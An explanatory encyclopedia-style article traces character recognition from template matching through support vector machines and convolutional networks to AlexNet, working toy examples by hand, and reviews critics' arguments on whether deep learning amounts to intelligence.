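# Deep learning, character recognition and the question of what counts as AI

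## What pattern recognition, character recognition and deep learning are

Pattern recognition means assigning an input, such as an image or a sound, to a category based on its regularities. The term also names the research field that studies how machines can do this. One of its oldest uses is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of printed or handwritten text into characters that a computer can store and search. Deep learning is a way of training neural networks, which are programs made of many connected numerical units. Most current software for recognising images, transcribing speech and holding conversations depends on deep learning.

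Character readers were once a research problem in artificial intelligence (AI). Today they are included with scanners and phones, and few people think of them as intelligent. Some people say that deep learning is the same sort of thing on a larger scale and should not be called intelligence either. Others reply that people stop calling any technique intelligent once it works. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from people using the same few words for different things.

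### Classifiers, training and generalisation

A classifier is a program that maps an input to one of a set of categories. Mathematically, it is a function f that takes measurements X and returns a guess f(X) at the true category Y. It makes an error whenever f(X) differs from Y. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), uses the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. Males are more common at counts up to eight rings and females from nine upwards, so the most accurate classifier that uses only the ring count guesses "male" up to eight and "female" from nine. It is still often wrong, because the two sexes have similar shells.

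A character reader does the same job with more measurements. For a small image of a single digit, X might be the brightness of 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 grid, and Y one of the ten digits. The abalone rule came from counting snails, but there are too many possible digit images to count in this way. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ of them, a number 78 digits long. The function has to come from what a person already knows or from a limited set of examples.

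In the first case a programmer writes the rules. One rule might be that a closed loop on top of a stroke running down the right-hand side is a 9, with exceptions for people who leave the loop open. Symbolic AI, which dominated AI research from the late 1950s to the 1980s, generally worked this way, representing knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Its main commercial product was the expert system. In the report *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991), an AI researcher at Northwestern University, describes how AI specialists built these systems by finding out what an expert knew and writing it down as rules that a machine could follow. Hardt and Recht add that the rules left little room for adapting to new information.

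The alternative is training, in which a procedure adjusts the program using examples labeled with the right answer. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early machine of this kind, the Perceptron, in 1957. It had 400 light sensors, which produced an image of 20 by 20 pixels, and it sorted images into two classes. It multiplied each pixel by a weight, added up the results, and chose the first class if the sum was positive and the second if not. In modern notation, it replaced the weights w with w + yx after each mistake, where x is the pixels and y is the right answer (+1 for the first class, −1 for the second). A theorem shows that if any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this procedure will make only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a set.

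The Perceptron was a simple neural network, a program made of connected numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections using examples. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before. Classifiers use features, which are measured properties of the input, such as the presence of a vertical stroke. In many older systems, engineers chose the features and training determined only how to classify the input from them. The extra layers let a deep network learn its own features from the raw data.

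A program could get every training example right by storing each one with its label. Researchers therefore hold some examples back to measure generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. At the end of the 1980s, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network on 9,840 digits, most of them from handwritten ZIP codes (American postal codes) on mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* reports that the network misread 1.1% of these digits and 3.4% of the 2,707 digits held back for testing. The network read all 700 printed digits in the test set correctly, so its error rate on the handwritten ones was about 4.6%.

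Generalisation in this sense requires only that the classifier do "more of the same", as Hardt and Recht put it, on new examples from the same source as the old ones. A digit reader that scores well on new ZIP codes has generalised, even though it would be useless for digits written in Arabic script or for a photograph of a cat.

The line between written and learned rules is blurred, because people can build knowledge into a network before automatic training begins. Le Cun and colleagues knew that a detector for some small shape is likely to be useful anywhere in an image, so they forced their network to apply the same detectors at every position, a design now known as a convolutional network. As a result, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent numbers for training to adjust. They argued that a network without such built-in knowledge would have had far too many adjustable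 numbers to generalise correctly.

### Tasks and methods

OCR is a task defined by its input and output, and any method that gets from one to the other will do. Engineers have compared characters with stored examples pixel by pixel, written rules about strokes, and trained neural networks. They have also trained support vector machines, which separate two categories by the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each. Deep learning, by contrast, is a method that can be used to read digits, transcribe speech, translate, or choose moves in the board game Go.

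The claim that deep learning is "just better OCR" compares a method with a task, and it is hard to say what would make it true. Two related claims do make sense. The first is that a deep network that reads letters does the same thing as older programs that read letters, which is plainly correct as far as the task goes. The second is that a network trained to converse does nothing different in kind from a network trained to read letters, because the same method produced both. The second claim is controversial, and the success of OCR does not settle it.

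Postal automation offers a neat case of one task with two methods. Before a machine can read an address it has to find it, which is hard on a magazine whose cover is full of other print. Srihari, Wang and colleagues (1987), in *Recognizing Address Blocks on Mail Pieces*, approached this with a "blackboard", an arrangement from AI research in which several specialised programs, such as a detector for postage stamps, post their findings to a shared store until these add up to an answer. *A backpropagation neural network in an address block classification system* describes an experimental system from MITRE, an American research organisation, for the same job on magazines. There, engineers trained a neural network to tell address blocks from other candidate regions by the frequencies in the image. (Backpropagation is the procedure that works back from an error at the output to find how much each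 connection should change.)

AI researchers have often cared more about the method than the task. When Schank arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had a program that could tell which number from one to ten someone had spoken. Schank decided that this was not AI, though it looked like AI to an outsider judging by the task. The program compared the sound with a stored prototype of each number, and Schank did not believe that this method would ever extend to all the words of a language.

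The word "generalisation" is open to the same confusion. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) separates three uses of it. The ordinary use describes a system that works on data its developers did not use. The second describes an algorithm that people can train on many kinds of data, although each resulting system is specialised for its own task. The third refers to the ambition to build a program that learns as flexibly as a person does, which Bender thinks far more problematic. The ZIP code reader generalised to new handwriting, and its method has proved general across tasks, but neither fact shows that anything learns like a person. Bender's description of the resulting systems as specialised fits the digit reader exactly. It is harder to apply to a single network that can translate, summarise and write computer code on request, and critics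 and defenders of deep learning disagree about how to interpret that.

### Three questions inside "is it AI?"

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included language, self-improvement, forming abstractions from sensory data and "neuron nets", so neural networks were part of AI when it was named, two years before the Perceptron. Bender regards the term as marketing from the start, used to present unrelated problems to a funder as one field and to keep the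 group apart from cybernetics, the rival science of control and communication associated with Norbert Wiener.

Pattern recognition research had already begun by then. An essay on the website 37steps cites papers on it from a 1955 computer conference and says that many researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were comfortable with either label, pattern recognition or artificial intelligence. The fields later separated. McCarthy's circle preferred symbols and logic, and work on pattern recognition and neural networks continued, in Hardt and Recht's words, "largely outside artificial intelligence", with its own journals.

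Given this history, someone who asks whether a program is AI may want to know whether it is intelligent, whether its method came from AI research, or whether people call it AI. The answers can differ for the same machine, as they do for the postal address reader.

The address reader takes a picture of an envelope, finds the address, recognises the characters, looks for a match in a database of addresses and prints a barcode that later sorting machines use. Srihari and Setlur, in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, report that the share of mail it handled successfully rose from 35% in 1996 to 90% in 2004. When it fails, a human operator types in the address from the image.

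Some people call the address reader intelligent because it does work that once needed a literate person. But it can do nothing else, and the work is easier than it looks, because addresses have a regular layout and the database limits the possible answers. A misplaced "SW" can make it fail, and the letter then goes to a human operator, who reads it without trouble. Most people would say that the machine is not intelligent, or at least not in the way the operator is.

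Whether the method came from AI research depends on the part of the machine. Srihari and colleagues published their address-finding method in *AI Magazine*, and the blackboard was an AI invention. The character recognition owes more to the pattern recognition community. If a neural network does the recognising, it comes from a line of research that was on the Dartmouth list but spent decades out of favour with most AI researchers.

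Whether character readers are called AI has depended on the date and the speaker. Schank wrote in 1991 that most people would no longer call them AI, though they had years earlier. Srihari and Setlur, who worked on address readers at the University at Buffalo, call the technology pattern recognition. *Postal Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the USPS Office of Inspector General, counts the OCR machines of 1965 among "early forms of AI". It also credits those machines with helping to read handwritten addresses, which is doubtful. By Srihari and Setlur's account, the systems of the 1960s sorted printed addresses, and machines did not sort handwritten ones until 1996.

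### Four views

Two of the main positions in the dispute are about intelligence and two are about the name, so a person can hold one of each.

One claim is that deep learning is only pattern recognition. In *On the relation between Artificial Intelligence and Pattern Recognition*, Barz accepts that current systems recognise patterns very well but argues that intelligence also requires the ability to invent concepts and a motive for learning them.

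The opposing view is that recognition is central to intelligence. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's group at Indiana University, treats high-level perception as the core of human thought. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982), Hofstadter argued that no set of numerical settings can capture the essence of a category such as a letter. If he is right, reading letters as freely as people do is a much deeper problem than office software makes it seem.

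Believers in the "AI effect" think that people stop calling a technology AI once it works. Schank argued this using the examples of character readers and chess programs, which counted as AI while nobody was sure how to make them work. On this view, people may refuse to call deep learning AI only because they have become used to it.

Finally, some think that institutions decide what gets called AI. In Bender's view, the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and what it covers at any time depends on what researchers, funders, companies and now legislatures find useful to include.

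## How machines learned to read characters

Whether deep learning is only pattern recognition depends partly on what a program does when it reads a letter. The main methods can be worked through by hand on images of three by three pixels, with each pixel either dark or light. In the first image, the letter I fills the middle column. In the second, the letter L fills the left column and the bottom row. The third shows the same I shifted one column to the left, which easily happens when a machine crops a character out of a line of writing.

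```
  I      I, moved left     L
. # .       # . .        # . .
. # .       # . .        # . .
. # .       # . .        # # #
```

A person sees two I's and an L. A program has only nine numbers to go on.

### Template matching

Template matching is the simplest method. The program stores one example of each letter, counts the pixels where a new image matches each example, and chooses the letter with the highest count. An I in the usual place matches the stored I in all 9 pixels and the stored L in 3. The I shifted to the left matches the stored I in only 3 pixels, the right-hand column, where both are light. It matches the stored L in 7, all but the two at the end of the L's foot, so the program reads it as an L.

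The pixel count is a poor measure of how alike two letters are. Moving the I by one column changes six pixels, while adding a foot to the moved I changes only two. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit readers, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues point out the same flaw, that two identical characters can be rated far apart if one is slightly out of line. Machines can still read a standard typeface in a fixed position despite this flaw, as commercial character readers did for years, but handwriting is much less regular.

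One repair is to store more templates. If the program also stores an I in the left-hand column, it reads the moved I perfectly. The nearest-neighbour method extends this idea by storing every training example and giving a new image the label of the examples most similar to it. Another repair is to change the measure of similarity. Patrice Simard and coworkers at Bell Labs devised a "tangent distance", which treats two images as close if a small shift, rotation or change in line thickness would make them match.

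### Looking for strokes

An engineer can also decide which properties tell the letters apart and have the program measure them. The program can do this with a filter, a small pattern of weights that it slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel underneath and adds up the results.

The vertical-stroke filter is a column of three 1s that fits on the grid in three positions, one for each column. It gives 0, 3 and 0 on the I, and 3, 1 and 1 on the L. The horizontal-stroke filter is a row of three 1s that slides from top to bottom. It gives 1, 1 and 1 on the I, and 1, 1 and 3 on the L. The next step is to keep only the largest number from each filter.

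| Image | Vertical score | Horizontal score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 3 | 1 |
| I, moved left | 3 | 1 |
| L | 3 | 3 |

The two I's are now identical because taking the maximum discards the stroke's position. The vertical score doesn't help because every image has a vertical stroke, but the horizontal score separates the letters cleanly.

Because this program ignores position, it cannot tell a T from an L. A letter T, made of the middle column and the top row, also scores (3,3). A practical character recognizer has to discard exact positions but keep rough ones. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give the example of a 7. An image is a 7 if it has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke near the bottom, whatever their precise coordinates.

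The two filters work because somebody looked at the letters and thought of strokes. Older recognition systems generally relied on hand-designed features like these. According to LeCun and colleagues, designing them took most of the effort, and engineers had to start again for each new problem.

### Support vector machines

With two scores for each image, each letter is a point on a graph. The I's are at (3,1) and the L is at (3,3). Any horizontal line between heights 1 and 3 separates them, and so do many sloping lines. All of these lines classify the training examples correctly, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer one.

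A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, which here is the line where the horizontal score equals 2, at a distance of 1 from both letters. This helps because new examples will probably resemble the old ones without matching them exactly. Suppose a half-dark smudge beside the foot of an I raises its horizontal score to 1.5. The boundary at 2 still classifies it as an I, but a boundary at 1.2, which also got every training example right, would classify it as an L.

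The classifier computes D(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of scores, w holds one weight for each score and b is a constant. It labels a letter L if D is positive and I if D is negative. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, turned the search for the widest gap into a standard optimisation problem. They fixed the scale so that D is +1 or −1 for the nearest examples. The distance from the boundary to those examples is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the widest gap comes from the shortest w that keeps D at +1 or above for every L and at −1 or below for every I. For the toy letters the answer is w = (0,1) and b = −2, so D is the horizontal score minus 2. The problem has only one best solution, whereas a neural network can end up with different weights depending on where its training starts.

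The examples nearest the boundary are the support vectors, and the program would find the same boundary if it deleted all the others. Boser and colleagues used this to estimate how well the classifier would do on new data. Their method leaves out each example in turn, trains on the rest, and tests on the missing one. If the missing example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the classifier gets it right. The share of errors therefore cannot exceed the share of training examples that are support vectors, a bound that does not include the number of adjustable weights.

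That mattered because real digits need complicated boundaries. A classifier can draw such boundaries if products of pixels are added to its list of measurements, which lets it respond to two particular pixels being dark together. The nine pixels of the toy grid have 45 such products (counting each pixel multiplied by itself), which makes 54 measurements in all. An image of 256 pixels has about 33,000 measurements, and including products of up to seven pixels raises the total to about 10¹⁶, too many to write out.

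Boser and colleagues avoided writing out the products of pixels. To compare two images, the program multiplies each pixel of one by the matching pixel of the other, adds up the results, adds 1 and raises the total to a power. The I and the L share one dark pixel, so with the power 2 the result is (1 + 1)² = 4. The program would get the same number by listing all the products for both images, with suitable weights, and comparing the lists. The mathematical idea dates from the 1960s.

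An SVM classifies a new image by comparing it with stored training images, weighting each comparison and adding up the results. This resembles template matching, except that training chooses the templates, and it has some of the same problems. An SVM trained only on the raw pixels of one I and one L also mistakes the moved I for an L. The wide gap helps with small smudges, but the tolerance for movement in the example came entirely from the filters.

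### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network learns its filters. Suppose the horizontal filter starts with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and let h be its largest result on any row. The program computes D = h − 2 as before, and the target is +1 for an L and −1 for an I.

The L gives h = 1.5 and D = −0.5, so the program wrongly reads it as an I. The error, which is the target minus the output, is 1.5. Training changes each weight by a small fraction of this error, say one fifth, multiplied by the pixel under that weight. All three pixels in the L's bottom row are dark, so each weight rises by 0.3 to 0.8. The L now gives D = 0.4, so the program reads it correctly. The I then gives h = 0.8 and D = −1.2, slightly below its target. Only the middle weight lies over a dark pixel, and it rises by 0.04. After many rounds with these two letters, the weights settle at (1, 1, 1), the same filter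 the engineer drew by hand.

The learned weights depend on the examples as well as on the design. If the weights start at (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), training on the same two letters changes them to (1.2, 1, 0.8). These weights sort the letters just as well, but no one would have chosen them by hand. Adding I's in the left and right columns to the training set brings the weights back to (1, 1, 1).

Rosenblatt's Perceptron also corrected its weights after mistakes, but here the correction is proportional to the error. This rule comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces a smooth measure of the total error. In a network with several layers, backpropagation calculates the corrections for the early layers. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so the program adds up the corrections from all positions and applies the total to the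 shared weights.

Real networks use many filters. The first layer of LeNet-5, the 1998 network of LeCun and colleagues, has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each produces a map showing how strongly its pattern is present at each place in a 32 by 32 image. A pooling layer shrinks every map by combining neighbouring values. The toy program kept the maximum, as many later networks do, while LeNet-5 averages each block of four values, multiplies the result by a learned number and adds another. Either way, the map keeps only the rough position of each feature. A second set of 16 filters detects combinations of the first features in the shrunken maps, and a second pooling layer shrinks the results again. The later layers combine everything into a decision.

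The last layer of LeNet-5 is a template matcher. For each character, the designers drew a stylised picture on a grid of 7 by 12, with one cell for each of the 84 units in the layer before. The network chooses the character whose picture is nearest to the values of those units, and it learns a representation that makes this comparison work well. LeCun and colleagues chose the pictures so that easily confused characters, such as a capital O and a zero, would have similar ones, which helps a later program that corrects mistakes from context.

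### One laboratory, the same digits

SVMs and convolutional networks, often described as rival schools, both matured at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Boser was an author of both the 1989 ZIP code network and the 1992 SVM paper. The 1995 comparison lists LeCun, Bottou, Cortes, Guyon and Vapnik among its eleven authors, all at Bell Labs. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) even presented its method as a new kind of learning network and drew it with two layers.

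Le Cun and colleagues trained all the weights in their ZIP code reader, whereas a year earlier the same group had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand. They kept the shared filters as a constraint. The first layer had four filters, each with 26 adjustable numbers that were used at 576 positions. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. About half of the test errors came from ZIP codes that had been split into digits incorrectly, and another quarter came from mislabeled digits, so the network was closer to the best possible score than its error rate suggests.

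A post office can pass a doubtful digit to a person, so the group also measured how many digits the network had to reject to keep errors low on the rest. It had to reject 9% of handwritten digits to bring the error rate down to 1% among those it accepted.

The SVM followed in 1992. Guyon, Boser and Vapnik tested it in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers* on a similar collection of digits from the mail, with 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained ten classifiers, each separating one digit from the other nine. The error was 10.5% with a flat boundary, 5.8% with products of two pixels, and 4.9% with products of up to four. The comparable figure for the network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) was 5.1%. The four-pixel version had about 4 billion potential weights and only 7,300 training examples, a combination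 that the usual thinking about generalisation would have ruled out.

This first SVM required a boundary that classified every training example correctly. Some digits in the mail are unreadable, so Guyon and colleagues had a person inspect the examples that most influenced the boundary and remove the meaningless ones. For the flat boundary, this cleaning alone cut the test error from 15.2% to 10.5%. Cortes and Vapnik replaced this requirement with a "soft margin", which permits violations but penalizes each one according to its size. Their error on the mail digits fell to 4.2%. Products of up to seven pixels gave 4.3%, with an average of only 190 support vectors per classifier. Because there were so few, the bound on a single classifier's error was under 3% despite the 10¹⁶ dimensions, and its actual error was below 1.5%.

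Small differences in results on the mail digits were hard to trust. The gap between error rates of 4.2% and 5.1% is 18 images out of 2,000. Cortes and Vapnik had also centred, straightened and smoothed their images, so part of the gain may have come from this preparation. About 2% of the test digits had lost pieces or gained stray ink when a program cut them out, and people misread 2.5% of the set.

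The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a public competition in digit recognition. Many entrants got under 1% error on images they had held back from the training data, but did much worse on the official test. NIST then disclosed that paid census workers had written the training digits, while the test digits came from high school students who were not especially cooperative. The held-back images also came from census workers, so low error on them did not show that a classifier could read the students' handwriting.

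The Bell Labs group responded by mixing the two sources to create MNIST, which has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Half of the test digits come from each source. MNIST became one of the most widely used tests in machine learning. The table compares the main results. The mail results come from Cortes and Vapnik, and the MNIST results come from the 1998 paper, except for the human estimate, which comes from the 1995 comparison.

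| Classifier | Error on mail digits | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.0% | 12%; 8.4% on straightened digits |
| Nearest neighbour | not given | 5.0%; 2.4% on straightened digits |
| Ordinary neural network, one hidden layer | 6.6% | 4.7%; 1.6% on straightened digits |
| SVM | 4.2% | 1.4%; 1.1% and 0.8% for later or modified versions |
| Convolutional network | 5.1% | 0.95%; 0.8% with distorted copies added to the training set |
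| Three convolutional networks together | not given | 0.7% |
| People | 2.5% | 0.2% (estimate) |

The nearest-neighbour row shows the problem of the moved I on a full set of digits. Straightening slanted digits before comparing them halved the error, with no change to the method. The convolutional network needed much less straightening, because its filters and pooling already allow for some movement. With tangent distance, the nearest-neighbour method had an error of 1.1%, about the same as an SVM.

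In the abstract of their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks outperform all other techniques. That is a fair but generous reading of their results, since the best SVM tied with the best single network at 0.8% error, and they put the uncertainty in the error rates at about 0.1 percentage points. The network had a clearer advantage in speed and memory. In their 1995 comparison, LeNet-5 took 0.04 seconds to read a digit and an SVM took 2 seconds on the same workstation. The network needed about a quarter of a megabyte of memory, while the SVM needed 11 megabytes because it had to keep some 25,000 training images. But the network took 20 days to train and the SVM took 10. By 1998 Christopher Burges had compressed the SVM so that it needed only about 60% more arithmetic than the network, with an error rate of 1.1%.

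Unlike an SVM, a convolutional network is designed to use the fact that some pixels are neighbours. If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, so that each digit looked like random noise, an SVM would do just as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage. The 1.1% error rate of Cortes and Vapnik is in a way more remarkable than the 0.95% of LeNet-5, because they achieved it with a method that contained no knowledge about images, in a benchmark study that lasted two weeks.

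Work on each method also led to improvements in the other. By the group's own account, they developed the SVM, tangent distance and a related technique partly to improve on LeNet-1, an early convolutional network, and succeeded. This prompted the network builders to improve their own designs. LeNet-1, which had an error of 1.7% on MNIST, has about 2,600 adjustable weights, too few to make full use of 60,000 examples. LeNet-5 has 60,000 weights, and in 1989 it would have taken weeks to train and needed more data than the group had. When they added 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits, LeNet-5's error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, and they concluded that still more data would help.

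SVMs continued to compete with convolutional networks after 1998. *Training invariant support vector machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf, 2002) reported the lowest error on MNIST up to that time. Its method borrowed the convolutional network's main idea, that a slightly shifted digit is still the same digit. Burges, who had contributed to the Bell Labs cheque reader, listed other applications of SVMs, to faces, speakers and the sorting of texts by topic, and found that in most cases they matched or beat the competing methods.

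### Reading cheques

Banks wanted machines to read the amounts on cheques, and judged that a machine would pay for itself if it could read half of the cheques, with errors on fewer than 1%, and send the rest to human operators. The 1998 paper describes one of the first systems to meet this standard on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques.

Recognising digits is only one step in reading a cheque. The system first looks for places where the amount might be, which is difficult on business cheques because they have no standard layout and contain other numbers, such as the date. It then cuts each candidate into pieces of ink. Handwritten digits often touch, so it keeps many alternative ways of cutting them. LeNet-5 scores each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as "rubbish", the class for badly cut fragments. A grammar discards the sequences that could not be an amount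 of money, and the system picks the best-scoring sequence that remains. If its confidence is too low, it passes the cheque to a person.

People wrote the system's grammar and its rules for finding and cutting the fields, while the recogniser was trained on half a million character images. LeCun and colleagues had hoped to show the benefit of training all the modules together, using errors in the final amount to correct every part of the system. They got this to work, but report that it made only a minor difference for cheques because they trained only a small subset of the weights this way. Their larger claim is that recognition improves as engineers rely more on learning and less on rules, and the digit experiments support it better than this product does.

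On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 31%. NCR built the reader into its equipment, and banks across the United States used it from June 1996. The 1998 paper gives its volume as "millions" of cheques per month in the introduction but per day in the abstract, results and conclusions, so the actual volume is unclear. On either figure, a convolutional network was doing routine clerical work on a large scale in the 1990s, long before the public became familiar with the term deep learning.

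### From digits to photographs

These systems already contained much of the later technology. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy reread the 1989 work 33 years later and found that it "reads remarkably modern today", apart from its tiny dataset and network. Hardt and Recht trace current machine learning back further, to the pattern classification of the 1960s, and argue that much of the ingenuity since then has gone into making new problems fit the old techniques.

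AlexNet, by comparison, had to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object appeared in a photograph. Researchers at the University of Toronto used it to win a major image recognition contest in 2012, and its success persuaded many others to take up deep learning.

AlexNet's training objective was nearly the same as one that LeCun and colleagues had described in 1998. LeCun's group began with a simple squared error, but found that it does not directly train the network to make the wrong answers less likely. They therefore added a criterion that improves the score of the right class while worsening the scores of the others, which amounts to maximising the probability of the right answer. AlexNet's designers also maximised this probability, using gradient descent on small portions of the data and backpropagation to find the corrections.

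The architecture was recognisably the same. Shared filters alternated with pooling, the maps became smaller and more numerous, and ordinary layers at the end produced the decision. The Toronto group kept the maximum value when pooling and used a simpler function inside each unit, which made training faster. The output was again one score for each category on a fixed list.

AlexNet was much larger than LeNet-5. It took in about 150,000 numbers for each colour image, compared with LeNet-5's 1,024 pixels, and had about 60 million weights, a thousand times LeNet-5's 60,000. Its training set was 20 times as large, with 1.2 million photographs instead of 60,000 digits, and each photograph contained far more information than a digit. Graphics processors, developed for video games, made the computation practical.

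The networks also became deeper. AlexNet had eight layers with learned weights, and by 2015 researchers at Microsoft had trained image classifiers with 152. The first filters in a digit reader and a photograph classifier can look similar because both respond to edges. In the photograph classifier, later layers respond to textures, then to parts of objects such as eyes or wheels. Nobody had to design a wheel detector in the way that the engineer with the toy letters had to think of a horizontal stroke.

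Training on digits would not have produced any of that. MNIST images each show one of ten digits, centred on an empty background. The photographs showed dogs, ships and musical instruments in different lights and from different angles, often with other things in the picture. A network that sorts them correctly has to handle many more kinds of variation, and its middle layers turned out to be useful for tasks outside the original 1,000 categories. Engineers could replace the last layer and train the network for a new task, such as classifying medical images, with relatively few new examples.

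Both networks could only choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas today's vision-language models can read whole documents and answer questions about them. The 1998 digit reader would have labelled a photograph of a cat as a digit, or as "rubbish" in the cheque version. AlexNet would have given a page of handwriting whichever of its 1,000 labels scored highest.

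## The view that deep learning is specialised pattern recognition

A network that can only choose from a fixed list of labels invites comparison with a character reader. The comparison is easier to judge as an argument with numbered steps:

1. A character reader maps images to categories, and it is not intelligent.
2. Neural networks that recognise faces, speech or road signs also map inputs to categories. They have more data and more adjustable weights than a character reader.
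3. More data and more weights do not change what kind of thing a system is.
4. So these networks are specialised pattern recognisers, and they are not intelligent either.

The second premise describes the networks it names fairly well. The first is harder to use than it looks, because the argument depends on why a character reader is not intelligent. If the reason is that it only assigns inputs to categories, then no classifier is intelligent, however large, and the third premise is unnecessary. If the reason is that a character reader is so narrow, a larger system might not be, and the dispute is entirely about the third premise. The critics of deep learning are relevant here because they give reasons for their view.

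### What the critics find missing

Barz describes products that match the second premise closely. A speech assistant recognises words and assigns them to one of a set of request types. A driver assistance system recognises traffic signs and the weather. In both cases, engineers wrote the responses by hand. The patterns also come from people, who invented the language and the rules of the road. Barz grants that a machine can learn to play chess or Go but doubts that it could have invented either game. Barz argues that people invent things because they are hungry, lonely or looking for joy, and that machines have no such motives.

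Barz also compares current systems to a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible sequence of sentences. A machine could converse by looking up replies in the table without understanding anything. This argument, a version of the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", is the weaker part of Barz's case. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of just twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine can store such a table, so a program that converses must produce its replies in some other way, and the example doesn't show whether that way involves understanding.

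The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that what deep learning mainly lacks is abstraction. He called deep learning, as people mostly used it, "a statistical technique for classifying patterns" and listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data and its inability to tell causes from correlations. He illustrated the lack of abstraction with the made-up word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but Marcus saw no way for a deep network to learn a concept from such a definition.

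A 1997 experiment by Marcus shows the difficulty on a small scale. He trained networks to repeat a number, using only even numbers. Each number was entered in binary, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. After training, the networks repeated some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example.

The training rule explains this. The input unit for 1 is off for every even number, so training never changed the connections leading out of it, just as it doesn't change a filter weight that lies over a light pixel. The output unit for 1 learned to stay off. "Copy the number" and "copy the number but leave out the 1" fit the training examples equally well, and the networks learned the second, which no person would choose. Adding more units and layers did not help.

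Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, based their case on character recognition. By then the best networks had matched people on MNIST, with an error of 0.2%, but they had trained on 6,000 images of each digit. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognise it in other people's handwriting, reject similar shapes, draw new examples, break the letter down into pen strokes, and make up other letters in the same style. Lake and colleagues think people can do all this because they learn a model of the letter, which they can use for more than recognition.

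"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" contrasts two approaches to intelligence. Pattern recognition aims to predict, usually for one specific task, while model building aims to explain, and a good explanation also makes it possible to imagine things that have not happened and to make plans. The paper's second example is Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had trained a network on 49 such games, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. On Frostbite, it practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than 10% as well as a professional player who had practised for about two. Later versions reached 96% of the professional's score but still needed a great deal of practice. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched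 the professional after at most 20 minutes.

A player who knows Frostbite can also switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The network would have needed retraining for each new goal.

A reviewer objected that comparing human players with the network was unfair, because the humans had years of relevant experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said that this was their point. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that a machine that learns like a person will have to bring prior knowledge to a new task. The commentary *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* (2017) also attributed the long training times to learning from scratch, but treated pattern recognition as a natural first step towards understanding human intelligence.

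### Curve fitting and causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks deep learning lacks a grasp of cause and effect. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for work that let machines reason with probabilities. Of all the critics, he comes closest to proving the third premise.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. The second, intervention, concerns what will happen if somebody acts, and the third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher level.

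Pearl's barometer example shows why predicting well from records is not enough to work out the effect of an intervention. Suppose the needle falls on 20% of days, a storm follows on 80% of those days, and storms come on 10% of the others. A program trained on the records will predict storms well, and P(storm | needle falls) = 0.8. Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand. If low air pressure causes both the falling needle and the storm, the push does not affect the weather. The chance of a storm is then the overall rate, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, which Pearl writes as P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.24. If falling needles caused storms, the chance would be 0.8. The records would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help to choose between the two.

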